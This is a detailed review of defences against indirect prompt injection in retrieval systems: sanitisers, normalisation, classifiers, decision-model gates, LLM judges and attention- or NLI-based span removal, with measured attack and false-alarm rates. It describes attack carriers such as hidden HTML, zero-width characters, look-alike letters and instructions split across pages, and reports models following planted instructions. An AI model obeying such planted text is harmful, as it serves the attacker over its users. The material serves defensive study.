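The best evidence on how much ordinary cleaning helps comes from the OpenRAG-Soc benchmark and a later attempt to reproduce it. In *Hidden-in-Plain-Text*, Guo and Wei (2026) built 6,200 pages styled as social media posts, each with an injected instruction in one of five carriers and a matching page without it. Their system retrieved five passages per question by default and told the model to ignore instructions in them. They tested several search methods and four language models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

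They tested three defences: an HTML sanitiser, NFKC Unicode normalisation combined with the removal of control characters, and citation prompting, which requires a citation in every sentence of the answer and has the model rewrite any sentence without one. Averaged over the five carriers, the attack success rate was 24.9% with no defence, 13.1% with the sanitiser, 21.3% with normalisation and 4.7% with all three.

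Ghadamyari and Habibi (2026), in *Decision Models as Retrieval Gates Against Injection and Pollution*, followed the same design with new data because Guo and Wei had not released their corpus. They turned 1,000 Reddit question threads into forum pages and inserted a harmless test instruction into each, such as to promote a product or switch language. They used nine carriers, including visible text. The search retrieved the attack page for 986 of the questions, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model then followed the instruction in 27.9% of cases. Sanitising and normalising reduced this to 13.1%, which is coincidentally the same figure that Guo and Wei obtained with the sanitiser alone.

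| ASR by carrier | Guo and Wei: no defence | Guo and Wei: all three | Ghadamyari and Habibi: no defence | Ghadamyari and Habibi: sanitised and normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden element | 34.0% | 5.0% | 26% | 0% |
| Off-screen text | 30.1% | 4.6% | 32% | 0% |
| Alt text | 27.8% | 4.8% | 38% | 0% |
| ARIA attribute | 9.6% | 5.1% | 29% | 1% |
| Title of a vector image | – | – | 36% | 1% |
| Zero-width characters | 23.2% | 4.2% | 1% | 32% |
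| Visible text | – | – | 43% | 40% |
| Look-alike letters | – | – | 20% | 17% |
| Code block | – | – | 25% | 26% |

In the reconstruction, cleaning almost eliminated attacks in hidden HTML, and the last 1% disappeared when the researchers added citation prompting. Attacks using visible text, look-alike letters and code blocks succeeded about as often as they did without defences. This is expected, since sanitisers are meant to preserve visible text and NFKC doesn't convert Cyrillic letters to Latin ones. For the purchasing assistant, cleaning removes (a) but leaves (b) about as effective as before.

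The average ASRs with all three defences, 4.7% in one study and 13.6% in the other, differ mainly because the studies averaged over different carriers. Over the five carriers they share, Ghadamyari and Habibi's average is about 25% without defences, almost identical to Guo and Wei's, and about 8% with all three. Every remaining success comes from zero-width characters. An average ASR for a sanitiser is therefore hard to interpret without the list of carriers. If most attackers on the open web hide their text, as Khodayari and colleagues found, cleaning will stop most of those attacks, but an attacker who knows about the sanitiser can use visible text instead.

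The choice of sanitiser also affects the result. In Guo and Wei's test, sanitising alone barely changed the rate for ARIA attributes, from 9.6% to 9.3%, probably because DOMPurify, the popular library they cite, keeps these attributes by default. Ghadamyari and Habibi removed everything outside a short allowlist, and their rate fell from 29% to 1%.

The studies got different results with citation prompting. Guo and Wei credit it with a 78% reduction in attacks that use visible instructions, which made up about half of the failures left after their defences. It didn't help in the reconstruction, where overall ASR was 13.1% without it and 13.6% with it. Ghadamyari and Habibi asked the model for citations but never checked them, so a stricter version might have done better. But a citation shows where a statement came from, not whether the user wanted it, so the purchasing assistant could recommend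 the supplier and correctly cite the supplier's own page.

A larger model didn't solve the problem either. The 70-billion-parameter Llama followed planted instructions in 57.4% of cases without defences and 21.7% with all three, possibly because models that follow instructions better also follow planted ones better. Adding a detector to the smaller model's pipeline reduced its rate from 13.6% to 5.7%.

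### Why cleaning made zero-width attacks work

Ghadamyari and Habibi inserted invisible zero-width characters into ordinary instructions. These attacks succeeded on 1 of 109 pages before normalisation and on 35 of 109 afterwards. The characters had broken familiar words into unusual fragments that the model couldn't interpret. Removing them restored a clear sentence, which the model followed nearly as often as any other visible instruction.

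Guo and Wei found the opposite. In their test, normalisation alone cut the success of zero-width attacks from 23.2% to 7.8%. Ghadamyari and Habibi acknowledge the contradiction without resolving it. The two studies may have hidden their instructions differently. Removing invisible characters deletes a message spelled entirely in them, as in *Reverse CAPTCHA*, but restores a message written in normal text with invisible characters scattered through it. Guo and Wei don't specify which method they used. Their models could evidently read many of the instructions before any cleaning, but the model in the reconstruction could not.

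The sanitiser should count invisible characters before it deletes them. English text almost never needs a zero-width character inside a word, so a passage full of them should be reviewed or rejected, not just cleaned and put straight into the prompt. The same precaution applies to look-alike letters. *ResumeShield* converts them to Latin, which could make a garbled instruction easier for the model to follow, but it searches for instruction patterns after the conversion, when the wording is easier to recognise.

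### What cleaning removes by mistake

Many websites use the same techniques as attackers for ordinary purposes. A product page may keep its specifications in a tab hidden until the reader clicks on it, and a sanitiser that drops every element set not to display will delete them. Text for screen readers is often shrunk or moved off-screen. If the picture in (e) is a performance curve, its alt text may be the only place where the flow rate appears in words. An operator can keep alt text from approved suppliers as a separate field, with stricter checks than the body of the page, but attackers could then use it to carry hidden text again.

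If the allowlist omits table tags, the cells run together and it becomes unclear whether "40" is a flow rate or a temperature. Repeating the column heading beside each value prevents this ambiguity, and also helps when chunking splits a long table. Captions need to stay with their tables because a caption may give the unit or test conditions for every number in the table.

Sanitising text in languages other than English can change the words as well as the formatting. The Unicode Consortium gives an example of a Persian word that means "a letter" with a zero-width character and "names" without it. Malayalam and Sinhala also need such characters to write some words correctly. The standard lists where they belong, so a sanitiser can keep them there and remove them between Latin letters. Converting look-alike characters to Latin, as *ResumeShield* does, may be tolerable for English resumes, but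 on a Russian supplier's page it would replace many letters in ordinary words.

The measured losses in speed and quality are small. Guo and Wei found that sanitising added 31 milliseconds to a median response time of about one second, and normalising added 5. The share of questions the system could answer fell by about two percentage points. Search quality fell from 0.462 to 0.450 on a scale where 1 means the right passage always comes first. In the reconstruction, the share of answers that addressed the question fell from 87.3% to 85.6% with all three defences. However, both studies used forum-style pages, which tend to contain few tables, captions or hidden tabs. The losses could be considerably larger for a product catalogue. To measure them, an operator can write questions whose answers appear only in a table, a caption or a closed tab, and compare the assistant's answers before and after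 cleaning.

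## Scoring passages and dropping suspicious ones

A sanitiser leaves visible text alone, so it won't remove the request in (b). A detector tries to recognise such requests by scoring each passage, and the system drops any passage that scores above a threshold. On the supplier's page, a detector may catch (b), and also (a) if it runs before the sanitiser. It will probably miss the false claim in (c), which contains no instruction, and a fixed rule handles the image link in (e) better. The detector is also likely to flag the ordering instruction in (d) by mistake. If (b) and (d) are in the same passage, the buyer loses the ordering address even when the detector correctly flags (b).

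### What each detector reads and returns

Pattern rules search a passage for known attack phrases, such as orders to disregard earlier instructions. They take almost no compute to run, and the operator can see exactly which rule matched, but they miss attacks that are phrased differently. In *Enhancing Security in LLM Applications* (2025), a scanner based on YARA, a pattern language that malware analysts use, caught about a quarter of the attacks.

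A fine-tuned classifier is a small language model trained on labelled examples of attacks and harmless text. Meta's Prompt Guard 2 has versions with 22 million and 86 million parameters, and PIGuard has 184 million. The *Llama Prompt Guard 2* page describes the input as a plain string and the output as a label, "benign" or "malicious", with an underlying score. The input doesn't include the user's question. The model accepts at most 512 tokens at a time, which a 500-word passage usually exceeds, and Meta advises developers to split longer text and scan the pieces in parallel.

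An operator can also use a general-purpose language model as a judge. The operator gives the model the passage, and usually the user's question, and asks it whether the passage is meant to make the assistant do something the user didn't ask for. This method is flexible, but it is slow because the model is large and has to write its verdict.

Decision models are newer, and TypeSafe AI introduced the first, Jev, in September 2026. The operator supplies a text and questions with fixed kinds of answer, and Jev returns probabilities or scores for all the questions in a single request. It never generates text, as *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (2026) explains. Kev is a similar family of models whose weights anyone can download, and *SecJev* (2026) adapts it to security decisions.

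| Detector | Reads | Returns | Typical time per passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern rules | The passage | The rules that matched | Under 1 ms |
| Fine-tuned classifier | Up to about 512 tokens of the passage | A score from 0 to 1 | 15–92 ms |
| Decision model (Kev-4B) | The passage and fixed questions | A score for each answer | 76 ms |
| Large language model as judge | The passage, the user's question and written instructions | A written verdict or score | 0.6–1.2 s |

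The times come from different studies and different hardware, so only the large gaps mean much.

### The Kev gate

Ghadamyari and Habibi placed Kev-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, between the search and the model that writes the answer. It scored each retrieved passage on three questions: whether the text instructs an AI, whether it is filler or written to mislead, and whether it is relevant to the user's question. They dropped a passage if it scored above 0.5 on the first question or above 0.95 on the second. They did not use the relevance score in this decision.

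When the researchers added this gate to sanitising, normalising and citation prompting, the attack success rate fell from 13.6% to 5.7%, or from 134 to 56 successful attacks out of 986. The gate stopped 86 attacks that had previously worked, but 8 that had failed now succeeded, perhaps because the model's answers vary from run to run. The share of ordinary answers that addressed the question barely changed, from 85.6% to 86.2%.

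On its own, the gate left ASR at 16.8%, worse than the 13.1% from sanitising and normalising alone. It is useful against attacks that cleaning misses. Instructions in visible text worked on 42% of pages before the gate was in place and on 25% with all four defences, so the purchasing assistant would still follow requests like (b) fairly often.

To measure false alarms, Ghadamyari and Habibi wrote harmless pages containing instructions for human readers, much like (d). The gate dropped 4 of the 186 that the search retrieved, an FPR of 2.2%. Because the sample is small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 5%. The pages also came from only eight templates, so the gate might do better or worse on other kinds of instructions.

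| Detector added to the other three defences | ASR | FPR | Median time per passage | Price per 1,000 passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.6% | – | – | – |
| Kev-4B, threshold 0.5 | 5.7% | 2.2% | 76 ms | $0.015 |
| Kev-4B, threshold 0.35 | 2.9% | 27.4% | 76 ms | $0.015 |
| 70-billion-parameter Llama as judge | 0.4% | 18.3% | 1,147 ms | $0.148 |

The judge stopped nearly every attack, but it also dropped almost one in five of the harmless pages that contained instructions. Scanning a million passages once, at indexing, would cost about $148 with the judge and $15 with Kev, a small amount in either case. The delay matters more if the scan happens while a buyer waits. Scanning five passages one after another would take about 0.4 seconds with Kev and nearly 6 seconds with the judge, although a system can scan them in parallel.

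The judge has two other drawbacks. The large judges in the study gave scores of exactly 0 or 1 at least 95% of the time, so an operator can't move the threshold to reduce false alarms while accepting a few more missed attacks. A judge also reads the attack as part of its own prompt. In 146 of 1,529 replies about attack pages, the 70-billion-parameter judge repeated the test marker from the injected instruction. This shows that planted text can get into the judge's output, though the judge wasn't necessarily obeying the instruction.

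### Why HTML worked better than plain text

Ghadamyari and Habibi also compared detectors by AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen attack a higher score than a randomly chosen passage without one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Kev scored 0.94 when it read a page's HTML and 0.87 when it read the extracted text. Two other decision models also did better on HTML. One scored 0.85 on HTML and 0.81 on text, and the other scored 0.75 and 0.63.

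The extracted text kept hidden sentences and image descriptions, so both it and the HTML usually contained the attack's wording. But only the HTML showed that someone had hidden the wording, and hiding an instruction to an AI system makes it more suspicious.

The researchers acknowledge that there may also be a simpler explanation. The HTML input covered up to 8,000 characters of the page, while the plain-text input was a single chunk, so the detector often received more of the page when given HTML. The researchers did not test the two explanations separately.

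Either way, they advise running the detector on the original page and keeping the sanitiser. The answering model should receive only the cleaned text. But a score for the whole page doesn't show which passage contains the attack, so the system may drop the pump specifications because of a sentence three paragraphs away.

### SearchInject

An injected instruction has no effect unless the search selects its page, and attackers may use old search-spam tricks to make sure that it does. Zhou, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *SearchInject*, therefore built a filter that looks for signs of both spam and instructions. It calculates three numbers for each page:

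- *r*, how relevant the search engine considers the page to the question;
- *a*, signs of search abuse, such as a title stuffed with the question's words, heavy repetition or text copied from another source;
- *i*, how closely the wording resembles an instruction, based on short sequences of words and characters.

A logistic regression combines them into one score:

*s* = 1 / (1 + e^−*x*), where *x* = *b* + β₁*r* + β₂*a* + β₃*i* + β₄*ar* + β₅*ir*

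Training sets the constant *b* and the five weights. The products *ar* and *ir* let signs of spam or instructions count differently on highly relevant pages. The formula for *s* converts the sum *x*, which can be any number, into a score between 0 and 1.

Zhou and colleagues chose the threshold using a separate set of 154 calibration questions. They picked the value that caught the most attack pages while quarantining, or withholding, no more than 0.5% of clean results. That value, 0.973853 (an *x* of about 3.62), caught 80.4% of the attack pages in the calibration set. A score of 0.97 doesn't mean a 97% chance of an attack, partly because the training gave attacks and clean pages equal weight, although real attacks are rare.

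For each question, the filter goes through the top 100 search results in order, skips any page that scores above the threshold, and stops when it has accepted ten. Because skipped pages are replaced, a false alarm doesn't leave the prompt short of material. But a replacement can be an attack page that ranked eleventh or lower, if its score is below the threshold.

With BM25, a standard ranking method based on matching words, the attack page reached the top ten in 94.1% of cases without the filter and 15.8% with it. Across three search methods, exposure fell by 83.2% to 83.7%. Ranking quality on clean questions dropped by no more than 0.0018 on a scale from 0 to 1.

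The filter slightly exceeded its limit, however, quarantining between 0.59% and 0.65% of clean results on the test questions. A threshold that barely meets a limit on one sample can easily exceed it on the next, so an operator who cannot tolerate more than 0.5% should calibrate to a lower rate.

The attack pages used four spam techniques that the researchers had also used in development, and the corpus consisted of scientific abstracts. The pump supplier's page is a harder case because it is a genuine product page that ranks well without spam, so the filter would have to rely mostly on the wording of (b). When Zhou and colleagues used the instruction signal alone, exposure was still 41.7%. Using only the signs of search abuse reduced it to 14.4% but lowered ranking quality much more, by 0.11.

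The study also couldn't show that the filter prevented hijacks, in which the model carries out the injected task. The researchers gave 104 attack cases to two small language models. The filter removed the attack page from 83 of the prompts, but neither model clearly carried out an injected task even without the filter, so there were no clear hijacks to prevent. Removing attack pages should help with models that do follow injected instructions, but this experiment doesn't show how much.

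### Why most alarms are false

Suppose the company's corpus contains 1,000,000 passages, 100 of which contain attacks, and the detector catches 80% of attacks and wrongly flags 0.59% of clean passages. These rates are close to SearchInject's, but they may not hold for another company's documents, and the number of attacks is hypothetical.

- Attacks caught: 100 × 0.80 = 80
- False alarms: 999,900 × 0.0059 ≈ 5,900
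- Precision, the share of flags that are correct: 80 ÷ (80 + 5,900) ≈ 1.3%

Only about one flag in 75 is a real attack. A person who spent one minute on each flagged passage would take about 100 hours to find 80 attacks, and the other 20 would still be in the corpus.

The table below keeps the same detector and changes only the number of attacks.

| Attacks per million passages | Caught | False alarms | Precision |
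|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 6 | 5,900 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 80 | 5,900 | 1.3% |
| 10,000 | 8,000 | 5,800 | 58% |

The first row is close to the rate that Khodayari and colleagues found on web pages, and the last row is roughly the share of resumes with hidden text. The same detector could therefore be worth a reviewer's time in recruitment but a nuisance on the open web.

The FPR in the middle row would have to fall to 0.008%, or one false alarm in 12,500 clean passages, for half the flags to be correct. A test with a few hundred harmless documents can't confirm a rate that low.

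False alarms also add up within a single question. If the assistant retrieves ten clean passages and each has an independent 0.59% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − (1 − 0.0059)^10, or about 6%. Refilling makes most of these losses harmless, but it doesn't help if the dropped passage was the only one that gave the pump's maximum pressure.

Another assumption is that false alarms are independent. Passages from the same supplier share a template and tone, so a detector that wrongly flags one is likely to flag others. False alarms then affect fewer questions but remove more passages from each. Zhou and colleagues warn that a low average false-alarm rate can hide one publisher whose pages the filter repeatedly quarantines. Operators should therefore count false alarms by source as well as overall.

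### Choosing a threshold

AUROC can be a poor guide because it averages over all thresholds, including many that no operator would use. Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2025), in *LlamaFirewall*, tested both generations of Prompt Guard on Meta's private collection of English prompts. The first generation and the larger model of the second had similar AUROCs, 0.987 and 0.980, but at an FPR of 1% the first caught 21.2% of attacks and the second caught 97.5%. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) likewise recommends comparing detectors at a fixed low FPR.

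Even these figures may not carry over to another collection of documents. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) compared 15 detectors on three benchmarks. BIPIA plants instructions in emails, tables and answers to programming questions. On AgentDojo and τ-bench, which test AI agents, the detectors screened the output of tools such as calendars and customer databases. The table shows the share of attacks caught, with thresholds set separately for each benchmark to give an FPR of 1%.

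| Detector | BIPIA | AgentDojo | τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 95.1% | 2.1% | 52.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 10.4% | 69.4% | 57.9% |
| Horizon-Labs | 37.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% |

PIGuard scores high on BIPIA, whose documents are the closest of the three to what a RAG system retrieves. That score may mainly reflect familiarity with the format, because PIGuard's training data included 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs. Liu concludes that detectors work on inputs that resemble their training data, and that operators should test them on their own system's text.

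The default threshold of 0.5 has no special meaning either, and the effect of changing it is hard to predict without measurement. In *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026), the larger Kev-9B averaged 0.47 confidence in its decisions but was right 62% of the time. In the gate experiment, lowering Kev-4B's threshold from 0.5 to 0.35 halved the ASR but raised the FPR from 2.2% to 27.4%.

A better method is to score several thousand harmless passages from the company's own corpus and set the threshold so that it flags no more of them than the company can tolerate losing. The company should then check the threshold on a second sample, because the false-alarm rate will look slightly too low on the sample used to set it. Both samples should include plenty of order forms, manuals and safety notices, because the false alarms will come from these.

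An operator can also set two thresholds. Ghadamyari and Habibi's design drops passages with a high instruction score, but keeps those with a middling score and uses citation prompting for the whole answer. Alternatively, the operator can send middling passages to a slower judge, which then runs only on the few that need it.

### Harmless text that resembles an attack

Detectors often learn to treat certain words as signs of an attack. "Ignore" is common in injected instructions, but it also appears in harmless text, such as a question about whether to ignore a warning light. Researchers call the resulting false alarms over-defence.

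Li and Liu (2024) built the NotInject benchmark in *InjecGuard* to measure how often classifiers mistake harmless text for an attack because it contains words common in attacks. They compared word frequencies in attacks and ordinary prompts to find these trigger words, then had a language model and three human raters remove irrelevant ones. Another round of generation and checking produced 339 harmless sentences, each containing one, two or three trigger words. The first version of Prompt Guard classified fewer than 1% of them correctly, and a popular classifier from ProtectAI managed 57%, not much better than random guessing.

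Li and Liu then trained their own detector, InjecGuard. They fed it every token in its vocabulary one at a time and noted which ones it flagged as attacks. These flags were errors, since a single token can't be an attack. They generated 1,000 harmless texts containing those tokens, added them to the training data and retrained the model from scratch. It classified 87% of NotInject correctly and took about 15 milliseconds per input. GPT-4o scored about the same but took nearly 8 seconds.

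Those results are from 2024, and newer models can do much better. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that the guard model Qwen3Guard wrongly flagged none of the sentences with one trigger word and 3.5% of those with three. Granite, another guard model, wrongly flagged 1.8% and 10.6%. A low false-positive rate on NotInject doesn't show that a model catches attacks, though. In Li and Liu's test, Llama Guard 3 let through almost every harmless sentence but caught only 28% of the malicious inputs.

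Removing the bias towards trigger words doesn't remove over-defence in general. Liu found that InjecGuard and PIGuard return identical scores, so PIGuard has had the same corrective training. It still flagged 29.5% of AgentDojo's harmless tool outputs at its default threshold, including a message confirming that a password had been updated. If the system stopped at every flag, about 60% of the harmless tasks would fail. The larger Prompt Guard 2 model flagged 0.6% of the same outputs.

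In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) found a similar pattern. Training on deliberately tricky harmless examples nearly eliminated false alarms on other examples written in the same way, but left many on harmless security-related prompts from public collections. None of the detectors they trained had both good overall accuracy and an FPR below 10% on those prompts, at any threshold. They chose the prompts to be difficult, so the rates don't predict what an ordinary corpus would produce, though a corpus of IT manuals might produce similar ones.

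Scoring passages is hard partly because the same sentence can be harmless in one place and an attack in another. *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (Rai, 2026) gives the example of a command to delete all previous output, which belongs in a disk utility's manual but not in a news article. Rai trained a half-billion-parameter model to read the user's question together with the passage, and tested it on 120 pairs in which the same sentence appeared once harmlessly and once as an attack. The model classified both versions correctly in 75% of pairs. ProtectAI's classifier, which was given only the passage, did so in 54%, a set of pattern rules in 17.5%, and the first Prompt Guard in 9%.

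Rai's model may outperform ProtectAI's classifier more because of its training than because it reads the question. Its training and test data came from the same generator, and hiding the question on the full test set reduced recall only from 99.4% to 98.7%, while FPR rose from 2.6% to 3.8%. The model also takes about 0.3 to 0.4 seconds per passage because it writes a short explanation before its verdict. It does not defend against (c), catching only 0.7% of 300 passages with fabricated facts and no instructions.

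Meta dealt with over-defence by narrowing what Prompt Guard looks for. According to Chennabasappa and colleagues, the first version also looked for subtler attempts to redirect a model, which caused too many false alarms because the classifier had no information about the user's intent. Prompt Guard 2 looks only for explicit attack techniques, such as orders to ignore previous instructions. It will therefore probably let (d) through, but it may also let through (b), which is worded as a polite policy note.

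### Attacks split across passages

A detector that scores passages one at a time can miss an attack split across several passages. Chunking can split an instruction by accident, but overlapping chunks largely prevent this. Ghadamyari and Habibi used 512-word chunks that each shared 128 words with the next, so any instruction of up to 128 words appeared whole in at least one chunk.

Overlap doesn't help if the attacker spreads the pieces on purpose. *Agentic AI Security* (2025) describes resumes that split an instruction across sections, so that it takes effect only when the screening system reads them together. The supplier could do the same with two product pages, defining "preferred vendor" on one and explaining on the other how assistants should treat preferred vendors. Each page might look harmless to a detector, but a question about pumps could retrieve both.

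Scanning the page before chunking catches fragments within one document. To catch fragments spread across different documents, the system has to scan the selected passages together just before they enter the prompt, because the combination depends on the question. However, a longer input can make a short instruction harder to spot. In *Enhancing Security in LLM Applications*, a classifier caught more attacks when it checked text sentence by sentence than when it checked the whole prompt, but it also raised more false alarms.

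An attack split across several documents may not form an instruction even when the parts are put together. *TopoGuard* (2026) describes attacks in which documents that are harmless on their own lead the model to a harmful conclusion when it combines them. It proposes representing the retrieved passages as a graph that links passages of similar meaning, so that a defence can examine how they relate as well as what each one contains.

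## Cutting instructions out of a passage

A span-level sanitiser tries to delete only the words of the injected instruction and keep the rest of the passage. On the supplier's page, it targets the visible request in (b), and also (a) if earlier cleaning missed it. It leaves the false claim in (c) and usually the image link in (e), and it may delete the genuine ordering instruction in (d).

Finding where an instruction begins and ends is the difficult part. The model may still follow whatever is left of it, and cutting beyond the instruction removes facts that the buyer needs.

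### Finding instructions through attention

When a language model produces a token, each of its attention heads gives every earlier token a weight, which controls how much that token contributes to the head's output. A Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters has 32 layers with 32 attention heads each, so each earlier token gets 1,024 weights. When the model follows an instruction, the tokens of that instruction tend to receive high weights.

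Geng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PISanitizer*, use this by deliberately making a second model obey whatever the text asks. The second model writes only one token, which nobody sees, so its obedience does no harm. The method works in six steps:

1. Give the second model the text, with an order to do anything the text tells it to do, and let it produce one token.
2. For each token in the text, average the attention weights within each layer and keep the highest of these averages as the token's score.
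3. Smooth the scores along the text, so that a run of high scores counts for more than a single spike.
4. Find the peaks and merge those fewer than 10 tokens apart into groups.
5. Delete the group with the highest score if that score is above 0.01.
6. Repeat until a round deletes nothing, up to five times.

The score of token *k* in step 2 is *s*(*k*) = max over layers *l* of (1/*H*) Σ *a*(*k*, *l*, *h*), where *a* is the attention weight and the sum runs over the *H* heads of layer *l*.

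The order in step 1 is unrelated to the user's question. When Geng and colleagues replaced it with the question, the answer score on one set of clean documents fell from 0.59 to 0.42. The model's attention was now on the facts it needed for the answer, so the sanitiser deleted them.

The tests covered six tasks with long documents, including question answering, summarising and code completion. When Llama 3.1 8B wrote the answers, an attack that combined several standard tricks succeeded in 27% to 97% of cases without a defence and in at most 1% with the sanitiser. About 80% of the deleted tokens belonged to the injection, and the sanitiser found about 90% of the injected tokens. Clean documents lost less than one token on average. Sanitising took about 1.8 seconds for a text of several thousand tokens. An operator can use a small open model to clean text for a closed model that writes the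 answer, such as GPT-5.

Attackers face a trade-off, because an instruction that steers models strongly also attracts the attention that the method uses to detect it. But a mild instruction might escape, as Geng and colleagues acknowledge. In their main tests, the plainest attack, a bare instruction, had the highest success rate after sanitising, at 4% on two of the six tasks. Item (b) is even milder than that bare instruction.

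Zhong, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Attention is All You Need to Defend Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, read the attention of the answering model itself and train a small network to interpret it. Their system, Rennervate, works as follows:

1. Let the answering model begin its response, and record the attention from the first 32 response tokens to each token of the retrieved text, in every layer and head.
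2. Combine these values with learned weights, across the response tokens and then across the heads, so that the most informative ones count most.
3. Pass the result to a network with fewer than a million parameters, which scores each token as injected or clean.
4. Average each score with its neighbours', over a window of five tokens, and delete the tokens that still look injected.
5. Report an attack if the longest run of injected tokens exceeds five.

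Zhong and colleagues trained the network on 100,000 examples, most of which contained a planted question unrelated to the user's task, such as one asking for the first month of the year. They tested it on five open models with 6 to 8 billion parameters, most of them several generations old. Attacks succeeded 61% to 86% of the time without a defence and at most 0.2% of the time after sanitising. The system wrongly reported an attack in 0.5% to 2.4% of clean texts. On unfamiliar combinations of tasks, it distinguished attacked texts from clean ones with 80% to 100% accuracy.

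Rennervate works only with models that expose their attention weights, which rules out most commercial services. The planted questions were also easy to tell apart from the user's task. A planted request to recommend a supplier, on a page retrieved to help choose one, may produce a less distinctive attention pattern.

### Comparing each sentence with the task

Natural language inference (NLI) models offer another way to find text that doesn't belong. An NLI model reads two sentences and estimates the probability that the first implies the second (entailment), contradicts it or does neither. It outputs only these probabilities, so an injected instruction can't make it write anything.

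Datta, Umble and colleagues (2026), in *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions*, built a sanitiser called SONAR on such a model. It compares the user's instruction *I* with each sentence *S* of the retrieved text, in both directions:

- *a* = P(*I* entails *S*) − P(*I* contradicts *S*)
- *c* = P(*S* contradicts *I*)
- *q* = *z*(*c*) + *z*(−*a*)

Here *z* is the number of standard deviations between a value and the average for that text, and *q* is the sentence's suspicion score. An ordinary fact, such as a pump's flow rate, neither follows from the user's instruction nor contradicts it, so *a* and *c* are near zero. An order to abandon the task should have a negative *a* and a high *c*.

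SONAR then removes text in four steps:

1. **Choose seeds.** Mark sentences whose *q* is at least 1.5 standard deviations above the average. Also mark any sentence that the NLI model considers at least 50% likely to be an instruction or command.
2. **Expand.** Add neighbouring sentences whose *a* is at least half a standard deviation below the average.
3. **Follow the links.** Build a graph that connects adjacent sentences if one strongly supports the other, and remove sentences closely tied to a seed through one or two links. This catches filler, such as a line announcing that a response follows.
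4. **Rebuild.** Join the remaining sentences in their original order.

Scoring sentences relative to the rest of the text helps detect subtle attacks. Datta and colleagues describe a technical manual in which most sentences have a contradiction probability of about 0.02. A fixed threshold of 0.5 would miss an injected sentence that scores 0.20, even though its score is about ten times that of most other sentences in the manual.

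The drawback is that SONAR can remove a sentence from a clean passage, because it treats the highest-scoring sentence as a seed even if none reaches the threshold. Datta and colleagues found that this had a negligible effect on the model's work, but on a product page the missing sentence might be the one that gives the maximum pressure.

SONAR's published algorithm also deletes everything between the first seed and the last. Suppose (b) is at the top of the supplier's page and (d) is at the bottom. The NLI model could reasonably classify both as instructions, and SONAR would then remove the specifications between them. Running SONAR on short passages instead of the whole page would limit how much legitimate text it deletes.

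Datta and colleagues report attack success rates close to zero across several models and datasets, and better results than nine other defences.

### Asking a language model to find the instruction

PromptArmor, which the survey of resumes used as a detector, can also sanitise text. It uses a language model to detect and identify any injected instruction. Ordinary code then looks for the closest match to the model's output in the text and deletes it. The method needs no training or access to attention weights, but the attack becomes part of the screening model's prompt, as it does with any judge model.

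*Self-Study Reconsidered* (Alimaskina, Shveykin et al., 2026) compared PromptArmor with two simpler methods. The paper studied models that write training data for other models, in the form of questions and answers about documents. The answering step resembles RAG because a model responds to a request about a passage that someone else wrote. The researchers planted 17 types of instruction in the middle of passages and tested six open models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. Another model judged how often the answers complied with the planted instruction.

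| Method | Compliance with the planted instruction | Clean text retained |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 87.7% | – |
| Keywords and patterns, applied to each sentence or paragraph | 12.6% | 100.0% |
| ProtectAI's classifier, applied to each sentence or paragraph | 22.0% | 93.0% |
| PromptArmor | 66.3% | 98.4% |

The keyword filter probably did best largely because of how the test was designed. Most of the 17 types were variations on a few templates and contained the same fixed phrase, which suits a list of patterns. Pattern rules did much worse in the earlier test of a YARA scanner. Even in this test, the filter missed instructions spread over several lines, such as those formatted as an FAQ, because some of the lines matched no pattern. It kept all the legitimate text, but the documents were research papers and patient records, so this doesn't show that it would keep the legitimate text in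 an order form.

PromptArmor's developers presented it as simple yet effective, but it did poorly in this test. The choice of screening model is a likely reason, since the developers had models such as GPT-4o in mind. Alimaskina and colleagues don't name the model that ran PromptArmor, but the share of clean text PromptArmor retained varied with the model being tested, while the classifier retained 93.0% every time. This suggests that each of the six models screened its own passages.

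Some of the models used for screening may have barely screened at all. With the smallest model, PromptArmor retained 100% of the clean text, and compliance with planted instructions fell only from 70.5% to 67.3%. With the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, compliance fell from 92.1% to 42.5%. The same models had followed most planted instructions when answering questions, so they were weak candidates for detecting them.

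A stronger screening model doesn't fully solve the problem. Geng and colleagues wrote their own version of PromptArmor with GPT-4o, and the combined attack still succeeded in 24% to 75% of cases on their long documents. They attribute this to the length of the documents. But when Zhong and colleagues asked the older GPT-3.5 Turbo to locate and remove injections from their test texts, only 8% to 10% of attacks still worked. The method's performance evidently depends heavily on the documents, the attacks and the wording of the screening prompt. For a RAG system, it makes sense to screen passages one at a time and use the most capable model the budget allows.

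### The cost of deleting legitimate instructions

PISanitizer did almost no damage to clean text in its main tests, but those documents were mostly articles, reports and code, which rarely contain instructions to the reader. Geng and colleagues also tested it on AgentDojo, a benchmark for AI agents, where emails and bills often contain requests that the user wants the agent to carry out. They cleaned the output of each tool before GPT-4o read it.

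| AgentDojo with GPT-4o | No defence | PISanitizer |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 48% | 3% |
| Tasks completed without an attack | 82% | 71% |
| Tasks completed under attack | 40% | 67% |

In 11 of the 13 cases where sanitising harmed a task when there was no attack, it had removed a legitimate instruction that the task depended on. One was a request to pay an amount by bank transfer to a stated account. An attacker could write the same sentence, so the sanitiser has no basis for deleting the attacker's version while keeping the legitimate one.

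On these figures, sanitising lowers the task completion rate by 11 percentage points when there is no attack and raises it by 27 points when there is one. Counting only completed tasks, sanitising is worthwhile if attackers target more than roughly 11 ÷ (11 + 27), or 29%, of tasks.

Few companies face anything like that rate. If attackers target 10 tasks in 1,000, sanitising prevents four or five successful attacks and loses about 106 completed tasks, or roughly 24 for each attack prevented. That is worth it if an attack could empty a bank account, but not if it would only bias a pump recommendation. A question-answering system would probably lose fewer tasks than an agent, because fewer of its answers depend on instructions in the documents.

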